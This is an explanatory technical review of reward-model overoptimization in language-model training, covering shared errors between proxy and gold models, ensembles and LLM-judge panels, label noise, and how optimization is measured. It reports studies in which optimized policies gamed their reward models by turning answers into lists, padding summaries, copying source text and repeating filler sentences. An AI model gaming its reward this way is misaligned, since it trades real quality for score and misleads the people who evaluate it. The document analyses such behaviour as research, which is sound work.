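An error that the proxy and gold models share can completely hide a decline in how much people like the answers. Suppose optimization adds 100z words to an answer, and the proxy gives z points for the extra length, the gold model gives z − z²/8, and people would give z − z²/4. People like the answers best with 200 extra words, but the gold score keeps rising until 400, by which point people find the answers no better than the originals.

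Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the shared error can't be recovered from the scores alone. Each score is the output's true quality plus the model's error. If any quantity that varies from output to output, such as a bonus for length, is added to the true quality and subtracted from every model's error, the scores don't change, so they fit both accounts equally well. Deciding between the two requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact checker, or a further assumption about the errors.

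### Reward models that differ only in their random seeds

How much two reward models' errors overlap depends on how early their training diverges. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Helping or Herding?* using T5, an older family of Google language models. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and which part of a common text collection each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

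The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to a source. The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary validation data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

In a best-of-n experiment, one reward model picked the outputs and others scored them. Models from the same pretraining run as the picker scored its choices higher than models from other runs did, and this difference persisted at the larger sizes. On both the Reddit and the assistant task, two models from different runs chose different winners out of 16 candidates more than half the time. A gold model that shares a pretraining run with its proxies would therefore score their choices too high. Even the models from different runs had the same architecture, text collection and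 preference data, so the experiment can't measure how much error these shared factors contribute.

Averaging over models raised the win rate against the reference policy's summaries, as judged by a larger T5 model with 11 billion parameters. Best-of-n summaries chosen by a single model of the largest size won 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five models from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from different runs reached 90%.

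Several exploits persisted even in ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs. During reinforcement learning on the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, though only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and preferred answers contained them no more often than rejected ones. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest string of characters they shared with the original post. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so averaging their scores didn't remove the reward.

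Counting lists or characters requires no judge, so the counts are unusually solid evidence that behavior changed, but they don't measure how much people would mind. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble fails because its members disagree about close cases that resemble their training data, but optimization can move the policy far from such cases, to outputs on which all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

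The study also compared two judges of the optimized policies. One was the larger T5 model, trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The other was PaLM-2-Large, a Google model that was not trained on those data and was prompted to pick the better output. Reinforcement learning showed more overoptimization when PaLM-2 was the judge, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew. Errors shared by the T5 judge and the reward models could explain this difference. But the judges also differed in pretraining and in how they compared outputs, and the team collected no human ratings of these outputs, so PaLM-2 may have underrated them.

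### Splitting one human dataset in half

A study can train both the proxy and gold reward models on human labels, so that the proxy doesn't learn from the gold model's labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each half. By the end of every run, the reward model that wasn't used for optimization gave a lower score than the one that was, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

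The split removes one source of shared error, chance quirks in individual comparisons. If a few raters in one half happened to favor answers with a certain phrase, the model trained on the other half would probably not learn to reward it. The two halves share almost everything else: the same pool of crowdworkers followed the same instructions, mostly comparing outputs from the same 52-billion-parameter models, and both reward models had the same pretraining. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in correlated ways. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the shared pretraining may have caused the test to understate overoptimization.

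In the worked example's terms, the two models' scores are h + c + e₁ and h + c + e₂. Selecting on the first score raises the second by 0.75 per point, just as it raised the gold score, while h again rises by only 0.5. The private error e₂ is unrelated to the selection, so it averages out. Splitting the data turns part of c into private error, but the second score still can't reveal whatever remains in c.

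To collect harmlessness data for Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful of two answers. Bai and colleagues explain that these comparisons taught models what to avoid, but not what an excellent answer to a sensitive question would look like. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which the team attributes to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A random split of the data puts the same kind of lopsided comparisons in both halves, so a second reward model learns no more about what a good answer looks like than the first.

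The team also compared the reward model's predictions with human judgments. Crowdworkers chatted with versions of a policy saved at different points in training and chose the better reply at each turn. The resulting ratings rose during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the competing policies wrote every reply in the crowdworkers' conversations, whereas during training the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had begun. When the team used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came closer to the human ratings but still didn't match them. The remaining difference is an estimate of the proxy's error relative to human choices, including any error that a second reward model would share.

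### How many independent judges a panel contains

Studies of language models as judges have put numbers on shared error. Most of them summarize it as an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges whose average would be as variable as the panel's. If k judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For m independent judges it is σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

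$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.4, two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and nine are equivalent to 2.1. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 2.5.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. But models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when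 they came from different companies.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the one chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared newer frontier judges (three Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) with five small open-weight models. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences.

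| Panel | Task | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Kohli | RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 1.99 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier | RewardBench | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier plus open-weight | RewardBench | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier | PKU-SafeRLHF | 6 | 0.41 | 1.96 |
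| Hossain and colleagues, frontier plus open-weight | PKU-SafeRLHF | 11 | 0.25 | 3.11 |

Using judges from different companies did little to make them independent. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 among the Gemini models. Adding weaker judges helped more, because the average correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07.

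A panel with a lower effective number can be more accurate. The eleven-judge panel was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs by majority vote, while a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3%, with an effective number of only 1.41.

The frontier figures also depend heavily on the benchmark's labels. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently misjudges 4% of the pairs. Each judge then appears about 92% accurate, and any two judges appear to have an error correlation of 0.46, although their real mistakes are unrelated. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that systematic label errors could distort their estimates. They report that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the result, but only for the open-weight judges, which make many more real mistakes. Label errors are less of a concern for Kohli's sentence task, because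 the panel's effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

A Gaussian model like the worked example gives a rough sense of how such correlations would affect a gold curve. If the proxy and gold errors have equal variance, correlation ρ, and no relation to h, the measured gap misses a share ρ of the loss, or 44% at ρ = 0.44. For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors, the winner's average overrating is at most σ√(2 log n / k_eff), apart from any constant offset for the prompt, where k_eff is the effective number of votes. With σ = 1 and n = 1,000, the limit is 1.2 points for nine independent judges and 2.5 points for nine judges worth 2.18 votes.

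The numbers in these calculations come from studies in which models judged fixed items and no policy was being optimized against them. Optimization can change the correlation in either direction. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, reward models' rankings of a policy's outputs agreed less after reinforcement learning, yet all the models still rewarded the same exploits. A low correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct-answer labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favored the losing response, so that one group of judges failed together. The correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but majority decisions became less reliable.

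### Gold models with quirks of their own

A gold model can also have errors that the proxy lacks. When these errors are in the opposite direction from the proxy's errors, they make overoptimization look worse than it is.

Suppose people are indifferent to lists, but the proxy overrates them and the gold model underrates them. Let the proxy score be h + e and the gold score h − e/2, where h is the value people place on an output and e is the proxy's error. If h and e are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.5, a one-point gain in proxy score brings on average 0.67 points of h but only 0.5 points of gold reward. The study therefore reports a loss of 0.5 when the real loss is 0.33. Training the proxy on the gold model's labels makes opposite errors less likely on text similar to the training data, because the proxy learns to score as the gold model does. On unfamiliar outputs the two models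 extrapolate separately, so their errors can still have opposite signs.

Kim and colleagues observed errors in both directions when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it couldn't recognize right answers to questions it had got wrong. A gold model could likewise give lower scores to a policy that has improved beyond what the gold model can recognize, and this drop would look like overoptimization on a gold curve.

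Researchers often check whether several judges make the same errors by measuring each judge against one stronger model. Afrin and Shihab show that any independent noise in the stronger model then appears in every judge's measured error, just as a mistake common to all the judges would. They correct for this by measuring the errors against two different standards. If the noise in one standard is unrelated to the noise in the other and to the judges' errors, it drops out of the covariance between the two sets of measurements.

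Finding two such standards is hard. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as candidates. The rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For the math problems, they could use the known answers as one standard, but the limit on hidden error they calculated from 80 certification prompts was still too loose to be informative. They estimate that an informative limit would require about 100,000 pairs of outputs.

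## Label noise in the proxy's training data

In the 2022 experiment, every label favored the output with the higher gold score, so the proxies' training data contained no label noise. Human raters are less consistent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which annotators typically agreed on 60–75% of pairs. Several later experiments have added label noise to get closer to real data, but they added different kinds, and two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can affect a proxy very differently depending on the kind.

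### Four labelling rules

Suppose the gold model scores output A above output B. A researcher can turn the two scores into a label in at least four ways:

1. A always wins. Gao and colleagues used this rule.
2. A wins by default, but the researcher then flips a fixed share of all labels at random.
3. The researcher draws the winner using the Bradley–Terry probability. A wins 55% of the draws if it leads by 0.2 points and 95% if it leads by three.
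4. The labels contain a systematic error, as when raters favor longer answers.

This comparison of the rules uses a hypothetical dataset where half the pairs are close, with gold scores 0.2 points apart, and half are clear, with scores three points apart. The longer answer is better half the time. In the last row, raters treat the longer answer as if it had one extra point.

| Labelling rule | Wrong labels, close pairs | Wrong labels, clear pairs | Wrong labels overall |
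|---|---|---|---|
| Higher gold score wins | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% flipped at random | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Sampled from Bradley–Terry | 45% | 5% | 25% |
| One-point bonus for length | 50% | 0% | 25% |

Random flips, Bradley–Terry sampling and the length bonus each mislabel about a quarter of pairs, so an error count alone can't distinguish them. Random flips look the worst on inspection because they reverse a quarter of the pairs in which one response is clearly better. In mislabelled pairs, the better response's gold score is higher by an average of 1.6 points with random flips, 0.47 with Bradley–Terry sampling and 0.2 with the length bonus.

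Human disagreement probably most resembles Bradley–Terry sampling plus some systematic error, because people hesitate more between two similar answers than between a good answer and a bad one, and many share the same tastes. Flipping 25% of labels at random is equivalent to labelling half the pairs correctly and tossing a coin for the rest, which is a fair model of raters who stop paying attention but not of raters who find some pairs hard.

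Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels to simulate human disagreement rates of around 25%, but the rate at which two raters disagree is not the error rate of either one. If each rater independently mislabels 25% of pairs, the two agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of them. Disagreement on 25% of pairs would require an error rate of only about 15% each. On this simple model, agreement of 60–75% corresponds to error rates between 28% and 15%, so flipping 25% of labels is towards the noisy end of the human range. The model ignores mistakes that raters share, which raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

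### How clean labels distort the proxy's scale

Noise-free labels also cause a problem, because they don't show how close each comparison was. If A scores 0.2 gold points higher than B, the gold model's Bradley–Terry probability for A is 55%, but the label always favors A. A proxy that already ranks every pair correctly can therefore reduce its loss indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. In practice, the scores stay finite because proxies make mistakes and training ends. But the proxy is still miscalibrated, because the size of its scores reflects how confidently it can predict the gold model's ranking rather than how strongly the gold model prefers one output.

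Sampled labels would avoid this. If A wins 55% of the draws, the loss on that pair is lowest when the proxy also gives A a lead of 0.2, so the apparent noise carries information about the size of the gap. Gao and colleagues tried sampling but got noisier results, so they kept the deterministic labels and corrected the scale afterwards.

For the correction they used soft labels, which record the gold model's probability for each output instead of just the winner. Let Δp and Δg be the proxy and gold leads of one output over the other, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The team rescaled each proxy's scores to minimize the average over validation pairs of

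$$-\,q \log \sigma(c\,\Delta p) - (1-q)\log\left(1-\sigma(c\,\Delta p)\right), \qquad q = \sigma(\Delta g)$$

where c is the scaling constant. If the proxy's lead is always four times the gold lead, the best constant is 0.25. Without it, a policy that gained one gold point would gain four proxy points, and the study would report a proxy–gold gap of three points that came entirely from the choice of units.

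Multiplying scores by a positive constant doesn't change their order, so best-of-n selects the same outputs. Gao and colleagues think reinforcement learning was probably unaffected too, because their training algorithm adjusts to the scale of the loss. This argument works for their main runs, which had no KL penalty. With a penalty of fixed strength, a proxy with larger scores would push the policy further from the reference policy.

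The size of the proxy–gold gap depends on c, but the position of the gold peak doesn't. Random flips also change the scale. If 25% of labels are wrong however clear the pair, the loss on a single pair, taken alone, is lowest when the proxy's lead is log 3, or about 1.1 points, whether the gold lead is 0.2 or 3. To compare the gaps of clean and noisy proxies, researchers therefore have to rescale each proxy separately.

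### What random flips cost

Suppose a share q of clean labels would favor one kind of answer over another. If the researcher flips a share ε of the labels at random, the observed share q′ satisfies

$$q' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If each label is flipped with probability ε = 0.25, a 60% preference shows up as 55%, half as far from an even split. The sampling error of a share near one half is about 0.5/√N for N labels. Measuring the smaller difference with the same relative precision requires halving this error, which takes four times as many labels.

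By this calculation, 46,000 labels with 25% flips carry about as much information on near-even preferences as 11,500 clean ones. With 35% flips, matching one clean label takes about 11 noisy ones, so the same dataset is worth about 4,100 clean labels. Noise increases the number of labels needed even more for strong preferences. Clean labels for a 95% preference hardly vary, so relatively few are needed to estimate it precisely, but with 25% flips the same precision takes about 17 times as many.

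A reward model doesn't estimate each share separately, so these multipliers are only a rough guide to how a proxy will behave. But they do show that an experiment comparing clean and noisy labels at a fixed dataset size also changes the effective amount of data.

### Random flips in an open replication

Coste and colleagues rebuilt the 2022 experiment with public models. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences for AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating this kind of training. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model scored them. The team made two versions of the dataset, one with every label correct and one with 25% of the labels wrong. They trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters for five passes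 over the data, reaching 60–75% accuracy on validation pairs.

The study mainly tested whether an ensemble of five proxies resists overoptimization better than one. The team trained all five on the same labels, including the same wrong ones, and varied only the random seed. They combined the scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest (worst-case optimization), and subtracting from the average a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores (uncertainty-weighted optimization). They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and PPO for 3,000 steps.

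In the best-of-n runs with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. (The abstract gives the largest gain as 70%.) Noise inflates the second percentage by lowering the single proxies' score, so the absolute gain may not be more than twice as large. For example, an improvement from 1.0 to 1.3 is 30% and an improvement from 0.4 to 0.7 is 75%, though both add 0.3.

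The paper also reports how often the ensemble's output gets a higher gold score than a single proxy's output for the same prompt. For uncertainty-weighted optimization with best-of-n, this win rate was 57.2% with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. With PPO, it was 60.2% and 63.0%. By this measure, noise made little difference to the ensemble's benefit. A win rate doesn't measure margins, so single proxies trained on noisy labels may have lost by more, even though they lost about as often.

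When the labels were noisy, the averaged ensemble still overoptimized under best-of-n, while the two more cautious methods did not. Variance measurements from the PPO runs may explain the difference. With noisy labels, the five proxies' scores differed much more from the start, and their variance grew about 2.5 times as the policy trained against their average, but only by about 20% with the uncertainty penalty. Training against the average evidently moved the policy towards outputs that some proxies overrated and others did not. Training against a single noisy proxy under PPO could also avoid overoptimization, but it required a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced gold reward. The cautious ensembles needed a penalty of only 0.01.

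With noisy labels and best-of-n, the largest proxies gained the most from ensembling. The uncertainty-weighted ensemble's win rate was 61.3% at 7 million parameters, 58.2% at 44 million and 73.8% at 1.3 billion. One possible reason, untested in the study, is that a large network can memorize more of the wrong labels in five passes, and each copy then generalizes from them in its own way.

Coste and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used the noisy labels to reproduce the 2022 best-of-n curves for different proxy sizes and amounts of data because they had found overoptimization hard to observe at the values of n they could run. Gao and colleagues had seen gold reward decline with clean labels, but they went up to n = 60,000. The replication therefore supports the general shape of the curves, but it doesn't show that gold reward would have declined over the same range with proxies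 trained on clean labels. Gold reward can also decline without deliberate noise, at least under PPO, as Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) observed in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* with a single 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and no added label flips.

### The same flips with more and less data

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, varied both label noise and the amount of training data. They reused Coste and colleagues' published outputs, 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, along with the AlpacaFarm gold model and the 44-million-parameter proxy design. They trained 32 proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with either clean labels or 25% random flips, using four seeds for each combination. They tested the proxies on 800 prompts.

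Gold reward sometimes rose and then fell with clean labels, but this pattern was more pronounced when labels were noisy or the proxy had less training data. This fits the idea that flipping labels acts partly like shrinking the dataset. A sharper test would compare proxies trained on 46,000 noisy pairs with proxies trained on 10,000 clean ones. The two should perform about equally if the fourfold rule holds. The study includes both kinds of proxy but presents their results as separate curves and doesn't compare them.

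Some runs had no peak to measure. For some proxies, gold reward fell from the first increase in n, so the best policy was the reference policy. In some of the noisy runs, at 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, gold reward stayed flat or fell over small and medium n and then rose at large n. Averaging over seeds could combine these shapes into a smooth curve that matches none of the proxies. Counting the runs that rise and then fall would also be misleading, because the count would leave out proxies that lower gold reward from the start, which are worse than those that raise it at first.

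Dataset sizes in the two studies also aren't directly comparable, because Coste and colleagues' earlier study used 46,000 pairs from 46,000 prompts, while Khalaf and colleagues drew their pairs from a pool of 1,000 prompts. Many pairs per prompt may help a proxy average out randomly flipped labels on that prompt, but they provide little information about other prompts.

### Noise that gathers at near-ties

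Aouad and colleagues used the more realistic Bradley–Terry rule. They sampled each label once, using the probability implied by the raw scores of their 70-billion-parameter gold model, and kept it fixed throughout training. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the clean ones. For each proxy size, the clean and noisy runs had the same starting parameters, order of comparisons and test outputs, so only the labels changed.

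A flip rate of 33.6% may be less damaging than the comparison with 25% suggests, because most of these flips should fall on pairs that the gold model scores nearly equally, where a wrong label does little harm. The rate also depends on the scale of the gold scores. If the gap in gold score were the same for every pair, a 33.6% rate would imply a gap of 0.68 points, and doubling all the scores would cut the rate to 20% without changing which answers are better. Sampled noise matches human noise only if the gold model's probabilities match how often people choose each answer.

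The study tests whether the highest gold reward a proxy can deliver grows in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The fit is measured by R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that the curve accounts for:

| Proxy size | Optimization method | R², clean labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6 billion | Reweighted samples | 0.991 | 0.947 |
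| 1.7 billion | Best-of-n | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 1.7 billion | Reweighted samples | 0.989 | 0.953 |

The trend held with noisy labels, though the fit was slightly looser and the 4-billion-parameter proxy had no noisy run. At 0.6 billion parameters, plain log M fitted the noisy results marginally better than its square root (R² of 0.954 against 0.951 for best-of-n), but the difference was far from statistically significant. The noisy data therefore support slow growth with M but don't determine the exact formula. R² also doesn't measure the height of the curve, so noise could halve the gold reward at every dataset size and leave R² unchanged.

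Aouad and colleagues prove that the same form of growth holds under Bradley–Terry noise, and they suspect that more comparisons are needed before it emerges cleanly. Their bound on the reward lost to noise eventually shrinks to zero, but it is too loose to offer much reassurance at realistic dataset sizes. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the gold scores, the bound at 300,000 comparisons is about 32,000 standard deviations, so the evidence at this size comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

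### Errors that more labels do not remove

Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels weakens a preference but doesn't reverse it, so the better answer still wins most of the time and can be identified with enough labels. The same is true when labels are sampled from a Bradley–Terry model. A systematic error, however, can make the worse answer win most of the time, and collecting more labels then increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

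The table gives the chance that a majority of raters picks the worse answer when several raters label the same pair independently. The better answer leads by 0.2 points but is shorter. In the last row, raters add one point to the longer answer's score and then choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities.

| Source of error | 1 label | 11 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% random flips | 25% | 3% | under 0.1% |
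| Bradley–Terry sampling | 45% | 37% | 16% |
| Bradley–Terry sampling plus length bonus | 69% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, but a reward model combines information from similar pairs. More data therefore helps a proxy trained on randomly flipped labels recover the gold model's ranking. If the labels are length-biased, more data instead makes the proxy better at predicting length-biased choices, and its validation accuracy also improves if the validation labels have the same bias.

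Even if every label is correct, a proxy can learn to overrate length when the longer answers in its training pairs also tend to be the better ones. In other experiments on the same kind of instructions, Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies give very long answers where a short one would have been better, though they don't measure how often.

Coste and colleagues' sample outputs show something similar. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a PPO policy trained against a single proxy named the right one, then repeated sentence after sentence that it was a major hub. Random label flips can't explain a preference for longer answers, because they affect long and short answers equally and so would weaken any link between length and winning rather than create one.

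None of the three noisy-label experiments biased the labels by a systematic rule. Researchers could test this with little more work than the existing experiments required. They could label pairs according to gold score plus a bonus for length, train proxies on increasingly large datasets, and evaluate the optimized policies by gold score alone. If the bias matters as much as this arithmetic suggests, gold reward should level off as the dataset grows, while accuracy on the biased labels continues to improve.

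## How to measure the amount of optimization

Errors in the gold model or the labels distort the height of an overoptimization curve. The horizontal axis can also be misleading. It shows how much optimization a policy has undergone, which researchers measure in several ways.

A measure of optimization can order the stages of a single method as long as it increases while optimization continues. It can compare methods only if it gives equal values to runs that have put the proxy under equal optimization pressure. It can set a stopping point only if a value from one experiment predicts when quality will fall in another.

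Possible measures of the amount of optimization are the number of training steps, the n of best-of-n, KL divergence, its square root d, the proxy score, and chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio π/π_ref and subtracts one, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio.

| Measure | Ordering stages of one method | Comparing methods | Setting a stopping point |
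|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Works while the settings stay fixed | Fails | Works only for a near-exact repeat |
| n | Exact | Applies to best-of-n only | Limits how much more probable any output can become |
| KL divergence or d | Works | Poor | Useful for the same method and proxy, with no guarantee if errors are heavy-tailed |
| Proxy score | Works | Better than KL divergence | Specific to one proxy and its scale |
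| Chi-squared divergence | Works, but is hard to estimate | Poor | Gives a guarantee, but a very cautious one |

### Ordering the stages of one method

For best-of-n, the KL formula rises with n and d rises with KL divergence, so all three measures put the policies in the same order. The choice of measure therefore doesn't change which policy has the highest gold reward. It changes only the spacing between policies, which affects how straight a curve looks and which formula fits it.

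In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This would happen if every update moved the policy about the same distance in about the same direction. Since d is the square root of KL divergence, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and a plot against steps has about the same shape as a plot against d.

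The same number of steps can produce different KL divergences in different runs. In the same study, the policy with 6 billion parameters had reached a lower KL divergence than the smaller policy after the same number of steps. With a strong KL penalty, the divergence levelled off as training continued. Changing the learning rate would also change how far each step moves the policy.

### Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n

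KL divergence works much less well for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar amount of optimization, so it may still be improving at a divergence where best-of-n has begun to overoptimize. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence can make reinforcement learning look safer than it is. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms.

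A policy can move far from the reference policy without affecting reward. Suppose an answer contains 20 places where either of two phrasings would do, and the reference policy picks each half the time. A policy that always picks the first phrasing has a KL divergence from the reference of 20 log 2, or 13.9 nats. No reader would notice the difference, but best-of-n would need nearly three million samples to reach the same divergence.

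A small, targeted change can do the opposite. Suppose the reference policy ends its answer after each sentence with probability 1/2, and so writes two sentences on average. Lowering that probability to 1/4 doubles the average length. Each decision to stop or continue adds 0.13 nats of KL divergence, and an answer now involves four such decisions on average. The total is 0.52 nats, which is between the values for best-of-3 and best-of-4.

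Best-of-n uses no KL divergence on changes unrelated to the proxy score, because how much more probable it makes an output depends only on how the output ranks by that score. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that this is close to the most efficient use of KL divergence, as measured by win rate against the reference policy. When the score used for selection also judges the comparisons, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of them, and no policy at the same KL divergence can win as much as one percentage point more. Reinforcement learning updates depend on small random samples of outputs, so they probably also change the policy in ways unrelated to the score, which would use up KL divergence without improving the score.

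Reinforcement learning and best-of-n line up better when optimization is measured by proxy score, which makes sense because both methods optimize it. They still don't match exactly. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger gain in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

A proxy-score axis also depends on how well the researchers have rescaled the scores, because one point can mean different things for different proxies. The scores are hard to predict, too. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for them, and their fits underestimated the scores when extrapolated to larger KL divergences. Researchers can plot gold reward against proxy score after an experiment, but they can't easily predict how many draws or steps a policy will need to reach a given score.

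### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works like early stopping in runs where they varied the penalty's strength, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. When a penalized run settled at some KL divergence, its gold reward matched that of an unpenalized run at the same divergence.

However, the penalty helped the policy find outputs with higher proxy scores at that divergence, although their gold scores were no higher.

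The apparent effect of the KL penalty depends on whether gold reward is plotted against KL divergence or proxy score. At a given KL divergence, gold reward is the same with or without the penalty. But penalized runs reach any given proxy score at a smaller divergence, so their gold reward at that score would be lower than an unpenalized run's before the gold peak and higher after it.

PPO limits the size of each update, so even the "unpenalized" runs were constrained. The limit slows the drift away from the reference policy, and the authors don't know why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

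In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, the best KL-penalized runs 16.81, and runs with no regularization 9.16. This isn't evidence against the early-stopping result, because the unregularized runs had trained long past any sensible stopping point. The experiment shows that some restraint is essential, but not whether a penalty beats stopping early.

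### Where the best-of-n formula comes from

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n follows from a short argument about ranks. For each output, let u be the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower. If no single output has a noticeable probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which best-of-n makes an output of rank u more probable. Averaging its logarithm gives

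$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the last integral is −1/n. The prompt, the policy and the proxy have all dropped out, which is why researchers can use the formula without measuring anything.

The assumption that no output has a noticeable probability is false for many prompts. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that without it the formula gives only an upper bound. Their proof gives each output an interval of ranks from a to b, where a is the total probability of all lower-scoring outputs and b − a is the output's own probability. Best-of-n returns that output with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so it contributes

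$$(b^n - a^n)\,\log\frac{b^n - a^n}{b - a}$$

to the true KL divergence. The formula instead integrates over every rank between a and b, as if each were a different output. The difference between the two is bⁿ − aⁿ times another KL divergence, between the winner's distribution of ranks within the interval and an even spread. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the formula is never too low. In effect, it counts a choice between identical answers as movement away from the reference policy.

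Take four equally likely outputs with distinct scores, and n = 16:

| Output, from lowest to highest score | Reference policy | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | under 0.0000001% |
| Second | 25% | 0.0015% |
| Third | 25% | 1.0% |
| Fourth | 25% | 99.0% |

The true KL divergence is about 1.33 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. Further draws can hardly change the policy, because it already returns the best output almost every time. Its KL divergence cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats, but the formula reaches 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n.

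Beirami and colleagues also prove that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the reference policy are identical. If that happens once in a trillion pairs, the formula is off by at most 0.007 nats even at n = 60,000. Gui and colleagues treat the formula as nearly exact because a language model can write a vast number of different answers. That is reasonable for essays and long summaries, but not for short factual answers. In a test that gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and used the model's own log-probabilities as the score, the formula was already well above the true value at around 20 draws.

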